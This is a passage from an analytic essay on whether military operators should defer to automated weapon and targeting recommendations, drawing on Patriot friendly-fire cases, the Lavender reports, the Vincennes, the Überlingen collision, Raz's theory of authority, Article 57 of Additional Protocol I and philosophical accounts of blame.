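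Later changes moved some of the judgement away from the battery. The Army tried out a fire coordination centre at battalion level, on the view that two people in a van could no longer run engagements safely. When it tested the centre with new software in 2006, friendly-fire incidents and conditions likely to cause them were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley, and crews were completing training events without meeting the performance objectives. These problems were nevertheless mostly ignored in the request to release the software.

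By 2017, the Army had accepted that Patriot is not always right and had added oversight to engagement decisions. Training included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught operators how to query the system to confirm or reject a classification. This last change addresses the lack of a rehearsed way to doubt a label. But Hawley also found that training was not substantially longer and that operators still moved on before they became truly proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 continued to occur in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

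### Who was held to account

The military neither charged nor disciplined anyone for shooting down the Tornado. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command concluded the crew had fired in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement. Investigators found no negligence. Central Command's officials attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, one of eight contributory factors on the British list, which also includes Patriot's classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training. The two accounts are compatible, but the American one gives readers much less reason to ask who wrote the rules.

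The F/A-18 case ended much the same way, after a longer wait. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its summary, partly because General John Abizaid, its commander, had asked for a review of the findings. A spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted". White's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, did not want anyone disciplined and said he did not hold the young soldiers responsible.

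The Army board had recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch, when the board thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considered this hindsight bias. The recommendation is hard to reconcile with Central Command's statement, unless the Army dropped it or did not regard a reprimand as disciplinary action. The only individual singled out in these accounts was directing the engagement, and no named senior officer is blamed in the published findings for the doctrine, the training or the unfixed software faults.

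### A crew that had time to object

The Navy shot down one of its own aircraft on 22 December 2024, and this time investigators found that the crew could have prevented it. F/A-18s were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces had been attacking with missiles and drones. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, also in the area, had a fault in its identification equipment. According to The Washington Times (2025), operators who had just come on watch did not know about the fault and saw the jets as unknown contacts, despite "multiple data points" that should have shown they were friendly. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that a data link had also been down for about three hours that evening, and that investigators blamed a false belief that both systems were working. The ship fired at two jets and destroyed one, whose crew ejected and survived.

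According to Task & Purpose, a military news site, the inquiry found that people on watch across the carrier's group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but "failed to apply formal forceful backup". Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. The finding is relevant to deference because it treats objecting as part of the job and as possible that night. The comparison with Patriot is imperfect because "unknown" is a label, not a recommendation to attack, so the sailors' main failure was not challenging one another.

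The Navy was also less forgiving. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quotes the Navy's statement that it had taken "appropriate accountability actions", which it did not detail. The summary lists poor cohesion and a lack of joint training opportunities alongside the missing backup, so it attributed fault beyond the people at the consoles.

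### Lavender

The Israeli military's Lavender system recommends people as targets. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. The officers said that Lavender used surveillance data to rate how likely each person was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that at its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

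According to these officers, early in the war the army gave sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, after checking a sample of several hundred names by hand and finding the system about 90 per cent accurate. From then on, officers did not have to examine why the system had marked someone or look at the underlying intelligence. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and described his own contribution as a stamp of approval. The main check was whether the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their military wings.

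Checking the target's sex would catch some errors, but not a man the system marked by mistake. The officers said such men included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or had acquired his old phone. If one in ten of the 37,000 names were wrong, the system would have marked 3,700 people by mistake. This is not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list, and the error rate came from a sample taken at one time.

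The officers also described constant pressure for more targets. By their account, the army often attacked marked men at home, where they were easier to find, and in the early weeks accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. A strike could therefore kill a man's family even if Lavender had correctly identified him as a militant.

The Israeli military rejected the central claims. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence sources. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions, and that officers assess the expected civilian harm of each strike.

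The two sides disagree about what Lavender produced and what the rules required of the people who used it. Both could be partly right about the rules if a written directive required independent examination and units under pressure skipped it, following an unwritten rule of deference instead. But the officers described approval from their superiors, which is harder to reconcile with the military's reply. Similar accounts from six insiders are serious evidence, but the insiders are anonymous, and outsiders can't settle the question without seeing the directives and the records of approvals.

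### How the two rules differ

If the officers' account is accurate, the two deference rules worked under very different conditions.

| | Patriot in 2003 | Lavender, as the officers described it |
|---|---|---|
| What the system marked | A radar track, as an incoming missile | A person, as a suspected militant |
| Time for each decision | About a minute, or under ten seconds on Hawley's figure | About 20 seconds |
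| What set that limit | The speed of the supposed missile | The demand for targets |
| Risk in waiting | Deaths among the crew or the troops they defended | Usually a delayed or missed strike |
| What users knew about errors | The Army had not passed on its test results | About one recommendation in ten was wrong |
| Who was harmed | Three allied aircrew | Palestinians, including people marked by mistake and civilians near the target |

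Twenty seconds is similar to the time a Patriot crew had, but no commander could have given that crew another hour. Most of the men on Lavender's list posed no immediate danger to the officer reviewing their names, so the army could have allowed more time by assigning more analysts or approving fewer attacks. Spending an hour on each of the 37,000 names would take a hundred analysts 37 days at ten hours a day, which would be a heavy burden in wartime but possible.

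The Army had kept the Patriot's known faults out of its crews' training, and the crews trusted the system. By their own account, Lavender's users knew roughly how often it was wrong and approved its recommendations anyway. They had less reason than the Patriot crews to be surprised by a mistake, and fewer of them could say their own lives depended on a quick decision.

The people at risk in the two cases also had very different influence over the force that could kill them. The Tornado's crew belonged to an allied air force, which held its own inquiry and pressed for changes, and White belonged to the same armed forces as the soldiers who fired. Within weeks of the first shootdown, American commanders changed the launch procedure and then took away Patriot crews' authority to fire. A Palestinian whom Lavender marked by mistake had no such institution to press his case, and no way to learn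 that he was on a list or to correct the mistake.

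## Whether a rule of deference can be justified

An operator who was right to follow a recommendation that proved mistaken was justified and needs no excuse. Excuses such as superior orders and duress matter only if she should have overridden the system, which depends partly on whether the rule requiring deference was a good one. A rule that saves lives during a missile raid may be indefensible when the system is listing people to target.

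### Raz's test for a directive

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the best-known account of when people should obey an authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks how subjecting one person's will to another's can be justified. He answers by treating authority as a service to the people who obey it.

A directive should rest on reasons that already apply to its recipients, a requirement Raz calls the dependence thesis. An air-defence operator already has reason to stop missiles and to spare friendly crews, so a deference rule should serve those aims. The rule fails this requirement if a headquarters issues it to keep up its daily figures or to have somebody to blame after an accident.

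The test is the normal justification thesis, which holds that a directive binds a person if she would do better, by the reasons that already apply to her, by trying to follow it than by relying on her own judgement. *The Service Conception*, an article on Raz's theory, compares intending to be guided by the authority's command with not intending to. The test therefore compares two ways of deciding, so the outcome of a single case cannot settle it.

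A justified directive replaces some of the person's own reasons. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, quotes Raz's remark that an authority's decision is "not just another reason to be added to the others". Raz calls a reason not to act on certain other reasons an exclusionary reason. Moreso (2024), in *On the Exclusionary Scope of Razian Reasons*, explains that on this view a legal norm combines a reason to do what it prescribes with a second reason not to act on considerations against it. An operator under such a rule may still notice and report that a track looks odd, but she should not hold fire for that reason.

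There is a sensible idea behind this exclusion. Suppose the software has labelled a track as a missile because of its speed and heading. An operator who reads the same speed and heading off her screen, and then holds fire, has added no evidence. She has substituted her own reading of two numbers for the software's, and if the software reads them better, she will make more mistakes than if she had deferred. The argument does not cover evidence that neither the software nor the people who wrote the rule took into account, such as a pilot's radio call asking to land. Even Raz's admirers dispute how far the exclusion reaches, and Moreso is one of the doubters.

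Raz also distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. A long sum can be off by thousands without anyone noticing until they redo it, whereas a whole-number total is clearly wrong if exactly one of the figures has a fraction. He left open whether a clearly mistaken directive still binds, but pointed out that an exception for clear mistakes would not defeat the purpose of having an authority, since people can spot them without redoing the reasoning. If a target classified as a missile has been circling the airfield for ten minutes, an operator could likewise refuse to fire without rechecking every classification the system makes.

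The commander is the authority. The system's label is only evidence, and Raz's test applies to the commander's instruction to treat it as conclusive.

### Objections to Raz

Darwall (2011) argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that helping people do what they have reason to do is the wrong kind of justification for authority over them. A neighbour with a fine record on the stock market may give advice worth taking, but has no right to give orders. This seems to me a good objection to Raz's theory of authority as a whole, but a weaker one to a rule of deference to automated weapons.

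Military law gives commanders the right to issue orders, regardless of their record. Raz's test can still determine whether an operator does well to follow a particular order.

Himma argues in a later article, *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, that deliberation never needs exclusionary reasons. If he is right, an operator can give the system's label the weight its record deserves, and with a good system she will nearly always defer. But his claim concerns objective norms of reasoning, and a crew with ten seconds to decide has a practical reason to do the weighing beforehand and stick to the result.

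The objection most relevant to weapons is Placani's, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. It is based on Raz's condition that people are justified in following an authority only if they can form reliable beliefs that it is legitimate. The Patriot crews of 2003 would have struggled to meet this condition because the Army had not passed on its test results. A force that wants its operators to defer for good reasons has to tell them how often the system is wrong and what it gets wrong.

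### An example with 1,000 recommendations

Raz's test depends partly on counting. In an invented example, a system makes 1,000 engagement recommendations, 980 against real threats and 20 against friendly aircraft. Shooting down a friendly aircraft kills its crew of two, and missing a threat kills one person on average.

If operators always defer, they shoot down all 20 friendly aircraft and kill 40 people. Suppose instead that they may override whenever they doubt a label, and that they save half the friendly aircraft but also reject 5 per cent of the real threats. They then kill 20 people in the other 10 aircraft, and the 49 threats they let through kill 49 more, for a total of 69 deaths. A narrower rule lets them override only on specific contrary evidence, such as a flight plan that puts a returning aircraft at that place and time. If they save six friendly aircraft and reject two real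 threats under this rule, 28 people die in the other 14 aircraft and the two threats kill two more, for a total of 30.

Now suppose that 800 recommendations are correct and 200 mark friendly aircraft, while the operators catch and reject the same shares as before.

| Rule | Deaths with 980 correct, 20 friendly | Deaths with 800 correct, 200 friendly |
|---|---|---|
| Always defer | 40 | 400 |
| Override freely | 69 | 240 |
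| Override only on specific contrary evidence | 30 | About 282 |

Free override is the worst rule when few aircraft are friendly and the best when many are, even though the operators are equally skilled in both settings, because their doubts are more often correct when more aircraft are friendly. With 20 friendly aircraft in 1,000, operators who override freely reject 59 tracks, of which only 10 are friendly, so doubt alone is correct about 17 per cent of the time. Firing on such a track leads to the loss of 0.34 lives on average, compared with 0.83 for holding fire. With 200 friendly aircraft in 1,000, the operators reject 140 tracks, of which 100 are friendly, and holding fire is clearly better.

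In the first setting, by contrast, six of the eight tracks that operators reject on specific evidence are friendly, so firing leads to 1.5 deaths on average and holding fire leads to 0.25. An operator who has only a hunch is therefore justified in following the system, even if the aircraft turns out to be friendly, but an operator who has the flight plan in front of her is not justified in firing.

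With these catch and rejection rates, always deferring is the best rule only if the system's error rate is below about 0.34 per cent (one wrong recommendation in 295). The narrow rule is best between that rate and about 10.7 per cent, and free override is best above that. In Patriot's eleven engagements in 2003, the error rate was 18 per cent. Nobody knows how many friendly aircraft the crews would have saved with more freedom to override, or how many missiles they would have let through, so we can't tell from this rate how much freedom they should have had.

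The harm done by a missed threat also matters. In the first setting, the narrow rule saves 12 aircrew but leads to two missed threats, so always deferring becomes the better rule if a missed threat kills more than six people on average. A ballistic missile aimed at a barracks could easily kill that many. With Lavender, on the officers' account, delaying a strike usually did little harm, so the case for a rule that discouraged checking is much weaker.

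The example counts a death from a friendly missile the same as a death from an enemy one. Many people would count the friendly-fire death as worse, because they think killing someone is worse than failing to save someone. In the first setting, they would have to count it almost six times as much before free override became the best rule.

Better training could also lower the operators' 5 per cent rate of wrong refusals. If the rate fell to 1 per cent, free override in the first setting would lead to just under 30 deaths, about the same as the narrow rule. To defend a deference rule fairly, a force should compare it with how well operators could judge after training that the force could reasonably have given them, not only with how well they judge without it.

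### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship shot it down about seven minutes after detecting it on radar. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's memories.

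The tapes show the airliner climbing the whole way, to about 12,950 feet when the missile was launched. Yet in about the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer reported that it was descending. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed this on without checking the readout in front of him, which would have shown the height increasing. One supervisor later remembered a height of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft reached only as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

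The crew also thought the aircraft had sent a military identification code. An operator had left his equipment interrogating the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away, so the reply may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's command-and-decision system never attached that code to Flight 655. A sailor checked the airline schedule but overlooked Flight 655, which Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes partly to the dark control room, a time-zone change and the flight's late departure. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation for the crew's errors, meaning that people under stress unconsciously bend new data to fit a story they already believe.

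Fogarty concluded that the captain "might not have engaged" if he had relied on the system's data alone. Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the misreading mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have determined the decision to fire, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and the captain had very little time left.

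The case is good evidence for checking an alarming report against the sensors, but much weaker evidence for obeying engagement recommendations, because Aegis made none. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that people still had to make that judgement. An operator had labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" as it left the coast. Under a rule to engage every track with that label, the crew would have killed the same 290 people even if they had misread nothing.

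### The rule to obey collision-avoidance commands

Civil aviation has a strict deference rule that works. Airliners carry a device that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and, if there is a risk of collision, commands the pilot to climb or descend. In Europe, pilots must follow the command immediately, even if an air traffic controller instructs otherwise, and must never manoeuvre the opposite way. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* sets out the rule, which makes an exception when obeying would endanger the aircraft.

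The rule was less clear on 1 July 2002, when a Russian Tupolev with 69 people aboard and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, gives a timeline of the last minute. A Swiss controller, alone on duty and working at two screens, told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance device commanded a climb, while the Boeing's commanded a descent. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the command to climb, but was told that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended and collided 36 seconds after the devices' commands, killing everyone aboard.

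Each crew had followed the procedures it had learned. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important safeguard and the device as an additional aid. The Boeing operator's manual clearly required pilots to obey the device. German investigators criticised the manufacturer's guide, which described the device as a backup to air traffic control. MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an article on a commercial aviation blog, quotes the investigators' conclusion that the collision would not have occurred if both crews had obeyed their devices. The article adds that the international rules gave the device priority from November 2003.

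This rule easily passes Raz's test. The two devices coordinate their commands so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. A pilot who follows her own judgement can therefore ruin the other pilot's correct response. The device also has better information. According to a safety notice reported by FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, a controller's radar updates more slowly and less accurately than the device does, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. Looking out of the window is no substitute, because the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that set off the command, as ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, warns in its procedures. Delay is also dangerous. According to EASA (2013), the European aviation safety regulator, a timely response from the crew is the most important single factor in how well the device performs.

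### Where the parallel with weapons fails

The most important difference is what a false alarm can lead to. A pilot who obeys an unnecessary command climbs or descends at about 1,500 feet a minute for a short while and then returns to the assigned height, whereas an operator who obeys a wrong engagement recommendation may kill everyone aboard an aircraft. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, deference would almost always be the better rule if following a wrong one killed nobody.

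Collision avoidance is also an easier problem. The device only has to locate another aircraft and predict its path, whoever it belongs to, and the other aircraft transmits its height. A weapon system has to establish identity, and sometimes intent, when an enemy is trying to hide both and a friend's equipment may have failed, as the Tornado's had.

The operator also usually has no counterpart whose safety depends on her obedience. Several batteries may need to coordinate their fire so that they don't all shoot at one missile and ignore the next. That is a reason to follow the plan for dividing up targets, but not a reason to believe that a particular track is a target.

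Even in aviation, pilots can depart from the rule of deference if following it would endanger the aircraft, and UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* keeps the pilot-in-command responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision. A weapons rule modelled on aviation would therefore allow an exception when there is evidence that firing would be disastrous. The closest military parallel is probably a warship defending itself against a salvo of fast missiles in empty seas, where delay is deadly and there are few other aircraft to hit by mistake.

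### What Article 57 requires

A rule that saves lives on average may still be unlawful. Article 57(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the precautions an attacker must take to protect civilians. The United States and Israel have not ratified the Protocol, but lawyers widely regard these duties as customary law, which binds all states.

Article 57(2)(a) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and not a civilian or a specially protected person or object. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) cites the quoted phrase as one of the few places where the law of war plainly presupposes a human decision-maker. States generally understand "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

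A commander who approves a deference rule for automatic fire falls under this clause because he has decided on attacks in advance. An operator who authorises individual launches probably does too, though less clearly if the rule leaves her nothing to decide. The commander might satisfy the duty by testing the system, limiting where and when it operates, and keeping it out of range of civilian flight routes. These steps would be enough only if nobody could feasibly do more at the time of an attack. An operator with a minute and a flight schedule can feasibly check the schedule, so a rule that forbids her to act on what she finds prevents a precaution that the law requires.

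Article 57(2)(b) requires an attack to stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The clause does not specify who must stop the attack, and lawyers generally read it as binding the people who carry out an attack as well as those who plan it. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to people with the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack.

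An absolute ban on overrides can't satisfy this clause unless somebody else can stop the attack in time. A supervisor could do so if the operator can report what she has seen and the supervisor has time to act, but with ten seconds left this would rarely be possible. The British declaration may relieve an operator of the duty if she has no authority to cancel, but it doesn't justify the ban, because it would be odd if a state could escape the duty by withdrawing that authority from everyone.

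The narrow rule is easier to justify. "Apparent" suggests more than a hunch, so a rule may require specific evidence before an operator cancels an attack, but it can't set the standard so high that she must fire at what is plainly an airliner. The Protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so a rule that presumes hostility is especially hard to defend for a system that marks people as targets. An operator who obeys an unlawful rule may have a defence under the law of superior orders, depending partly on whether the rule was manifestly unlawful.

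These duties protect civilians and others with protected status. They applied to Flight 655 but hardly apply to the Tornado or the F/A-18, because the Protocol defines attacks as violence against the adversary. The law therefore limits a deference rule least in the friendly-fire cases for which the evidence is best.

### Current policy on human judgement

None of the main Western standards for human oversight explicitly forbids deference rules. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 on autonomy treats its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" mainly as a design requirement. A system with a working override button can meet that standard even if the unit's rules make the button useless, although the directive's separate duty to operate weapons with appropriate care weighs against such rules.

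Provisions that the Senate Armed Services Committee put into its version of the annual defence bill in June 2026 would go further, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Systems would need human supervision, a means of intervention or termination, and fail-safe manual control. The department would have to keep records of how systems select targets, and a repository of failures and near misses. These would help with the problem of knowledge that Placani raises, because operators and commanders could see how often a system had been wrong.

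The draft also covers how weapons are "designed and employed", so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports on Senator Mark Kelly's part in the provision. The word "employed" extends the provision to the rules under which a unit uses a weapon. A strict ban on overrides would be hard to reconcile with the provision, unless the department argued that the commander had exercised the responsibility by writing the ban. The requirement to comply with rules of engagement would not help an operator whose rules contain the ban.

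The draft is not law. Senate Democrats blocked the bill on 14 July over the war with Iran (CBS News, 2026, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). The House passed its own version that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's draft. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that the final package could appear within days. It is still unknown whether the package will contain the committee's language on human judgement.

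Britain, NATO and Australia word their standards differently. A 2026 comparison in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, quotes the British standard as "appropriate human oversight", from a Ministry of Defence publication of November 2024. Wider British policy uses the phrase "meaningful human control", through involvement that suits the context. NATO's principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for appropriate judgement and care and add that "clear human responsibility shall apply". That makes some human responsible but does not settle whether it is the operator or whoever wrote the rule.

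Australia's March 2026 policy requires lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles and proportionate controls. An article in The Cove criticises it for not yet defining the standard for a commander who has 90 seconds to decide on an AI recommendation, perhaps from an ally's system. The article proposes that a legal officer ask whether the target can be distinguished as lawful on evidence independent of the AI, and that a second person approve strikes above a set level of risk, within a time limit. Like the narrow rule in the example, these checks allow specific contrary evidence to stop an attack. The article also proposes a warning flag for recommendations that rest on suspect data, which would change the paperwork and the later review but would not stop the strike.

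## The condition that a blamed person had a reasonable alternative

Suppose the operator at the airfield was wrong to fire. The slow, steady descent was good evidence of an aircraft coming in to land, and she approved the launch because the rule required it. Whether she deserves blame then depends on what else she could have done. Moya, a philosopher at the University of Valencia, argues that we should first ask whether a person should have done what she did. In his view, the question of whether she could have done otherwise becomes pressing only if the answer is no.

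Under the reasonable-alternatives condition, a person is blameworthy for an act only if she had an alternative that others could reasonably expect her to take. "Expect" here means demand, not predict. A commander may be nearly certain that a crew will fire at whatever the system labels hostile and still be entitled to demand that they look at the track first.

### Where the condition comes from

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the idea its best-known legal form. Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, quote his 1961 statement that the people we punish should have had the normal capacities to obey the law and "a fair opportunity to exercise these capacities". According to Nayfeld, in *Criminal responsibility*, Hart based this rule on liberty and justice, not on utility. The rule therefore forbids an armed force from punishing an operator who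 had no real choice, even if doing so would make crews more careful.

Brink and Nelkin extend Hart's idea about punishment to moral blame. On their account, a person is responsible for a wrong only if she had a fair opportunity to avoid it, which consists of normative competence and situational control. Normative competence is the capacity to recognise that an act is wrong and to behave accordingly. Situational control is freedom from outside pressure, such as a threat, that would deny her a fair chance to use that capacity. The operator at the airfield complains that she lacked situational control. She doesn't dispute her competence, since she saw that the descent was odd and could have held fire.

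How much a situation excuses someone may also depend on their competence. Brink and Nelkin suggest that we might excuse teenagers more readily than adults for what they do in groups, because teenagers are worse at resisting their peers. Likewise, a newly certified operator whose crew is waiting for a launch may have a better excuse than a veteran in the same situation.

It is harder to say why blame should require an opportunity to avoid it. Hieronymi (2020), in *Fairness, Sanction, and Condemnation*, remarks that philosophers often note this requirement for fair sanctions but rarely ask for the reason. One possible reason is that people need to be able to plan their lives around the penalties they may face. That would apply to a reprimand or a prison sentence, but less well to private moral criticism. An appeal to fairness may also be circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral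 Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) points out that someone who doubts that blame requires alternatives will probably also doubt that fair blame does.

The philosopher David Widerker asked anyone who would blame a person, "what, in your opinion, should he have done instead?" If the critic has no answer, blame seems out of place. Capes (2024) sets out the argument in *The W-Defense Defended*. A person is blameworthy for an act only if it would have been reasonable to expect him not to do it, and it is not reasonable to expect that of someone who could not have avoided the act. So nobody is blameworthy for what they could not avoid, a principle philosophers call the principle of alternative possibilities.

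This principle does not help the operator, because she could have held fire. But she can still use the argument's first step, which also covers alternatives that were possible but unreasonable to expect. Capes supports that step with everyday cases. If a friend expects you to devote every moment to him, you don't deserve blame for disappointing him, because the expectation is unreasonable.

*Frankfurt-Counterexamples and the “W-Defense”* argues that this first step is redundant if it rests on the maxim that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, and unsupported if it doesn't. The charge of redundancy is weak in the operator's case, because she could have held fire and so the maxim doesn't excuse her. Capes's examples also give the step some support that doesn't depend on the maxim.

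### The operator's argument

The operator can put her defence in this form:

1. A person is blameworthy for an act only if she had another course that others could reasonably expect her to take.
2. The deference rule left the operator no such course.
3. Therefore, the operator is not blameworthy for following the wrong recommendation.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) offers a control-based rival to the first premise. It argues that AI systems are not agents, so whoever starts one remains in control of it and can deserve moral blame if it kills the wrong person. The relevant decision is the last human one without which nothing would have happened. In semi-automatic mode this is the operator's approval, while in automatic mode it may be the order that switched the system on.

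This is a good way to find the people whose choices made a difference, but it doesn't show that anyone could fairly have demanded a different choice. If a robber holds a gun to a driver's head and tells him to start the getaway car, the driver's choice to press the start button also makes a difference, but no one could fairly demand that he refuse.

The second premise is more doubtful. "No such course" could mean that the operator had no way to stop the launch, that she didn't know of one, that using it would have done no good, or that using it would have required too great a sacrifice. These claims need different evidence, so it helps to test them separately.

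### Four tests for a reasonable alternative

Whether an alternative existed depends on the person's equipment and authority as well as their physical ability. *No One to Blame* (2026) discusses "nominal responsibility", in which a person is officially responsible but has no actual authority to intervene. An operator is in this position if the software ignores the hold-fire button on their console.

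**The operator could have known about the alternative.** She must have been able to know that it was open to her and that she had a reason to take it. An operator who skipped the lesson on destroying a missile in flight could have known about that option, even if she didn't. In Capes's version of the argument, someone who knows the relevant facts must find it reasonable to expect her to have taken the alternative. A board of inquiry knows that the aircraft was friendly, but the relevant facts also include what the operator could see from her seat.

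The alternative must have let the blamed person avoid the particular wrong she is blamed for. Suppose she shot down an aircraft that a neighbouring battery would have shot down if she had held fire. Nobody could blame her for failing to save the crew, because holding fire would not have saved them, but it would have kept her from killing them.

An experiment with a simulated delivery drone suggests that people feel less responsible when their only other option is useless. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched ten 40-second flights, each with an emergency such as bad weather. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose from six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of the actions selectable, depending on the group. In the last round, every action led to a crash.

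Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than those who could select two, four or six, and feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly among those three groups. Participants with one action could still reject it, but doing so could not resolve the emergency. Across all groups, participants rejected every action in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Faas and colleagues think that this option was probably a pseudo-choice, a choice in name only. They measured how responsible people felt in a simulation, which is weaker evidence about how responsible a real operator is. Holding fire was a real choice for the operator at the airfield, because it would have saved two lives.

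**The cost was fair to demand, given what was at stake.** The cost might be a punishment, physical danger or a lost career. The stakes depend on the evidence the operator had at the time, since she could not be certain that the aircraft was friendly. Let p be the chance, on her evidence, that the track is a friendly aircraft with a crew of two, and suppose that a real missile would kill one person on average. Firing then kills 2p people on average, while holding fire kills 1 − p. The number of lives she saves on average by holding fire is

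2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

If p is one third or less, holding fire saves no lives on average, so she was right to fire and needs no excuse. Holding fire saves an average of 0.2 lives at p = 0.4, 0.8 at p = 0.6, and 1.85 at p = 0.95. No formula converts lives into months in prison, but facing the same court-martial could be too much to ask of an operator with a weak doubt and fair to ask of one who is almost sure.

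### Five versions of the airfield case

In each version the aircraft is friendly and the operator follows the recommendation. In the first four she notices the odd descent.

| Version | Existed? | Could she know? | Would it have helped? | Fair cost? | Her excuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The override is disabled | No | – | – | – | Full, for the launch |
| Overriding brings a court-martial | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the strength of her doubt | Partial or full |
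| Overriding brings a stalled career | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Slight |
| The force allows overrides but never trains them | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Partial, often large |
| She had no doubts | Yes | Only if she missed something plain | Yes | Yes | Full, unless she missed something plain |

In the first version, someone has disconnected the hold-fire control, so the missile will launch whatever the operator does. She isn't to blame for the launch. But if she doesn't know the control is dead and never reaches for it, she may be to blame for not trying to stop the launch. Capes discusses a similar case that the philosopher John Martin Fischer uses against Widerker, in which a man called Stanley deliberately keeps still while someone else stands ready to paralyse him if he shows any inclination to move. Fischer thinks Stanley could be blameworthy for not moving if something important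 depended on it. Capes replies that Stanley is at most blameworthy for not trying to move and not seriously considering it. This seems right for the operator too, since the dead control explains why the missile launched but not why she never tried to stop it.

An operator who did try would probably still feel terrible. Brink and Nelkin recall Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, kills a child who has run into the road. The driver's regret, which bystanders would not feel, is appropriate but differs from guilt.

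When an operator can refuse to fire but is threatened with a court-martial, the only dispute is whether it is reasonable to expect her to accept the punishment. If p is 0.95, firing will almost certainly kill two people on her own side, and it seems fair to expect her to face a court instead. If p is 0.4, far fewer people would demand that of her. The alternative should be judged by the punishment she had reason to expect. A force that teaches its operators that refusal means prison can't defend blaming them by saying afterwards that it would have dropped the charge.

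A stalled career is a real loss and may mean a smaller pension. The incentives described earlier can make it rational for a careerist to fire, but they don't make the loss from refusing unfair. An operator who refused could keep her freedom and find other work. If she fired despite strong doubt, her excuse is weak. It is stronger near p = 0.4, where holding fire saves a fifth of a life on average.

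When a force allows overrides but never trains them, the operator knows how to override the system but has had no practice in recognising when to do it. Brink and Nelkin require a person to respond to good reasons regularly, though not always. By that standard, an operator who would have held fire if an officer had shouted at her to stop was not necessarily able to hold fire without the shout. Similarly, someone with agoraphobia might leave home only under imminent threat of death, and that does not show that she can leave for ordinary reasons. A force could use a simulator to measure how regularly operators respond to good reasons to hold fire. If only two in a hundred operators with the same training held fire when they saw such a descent, it would be harsh to blame one of the other 98.

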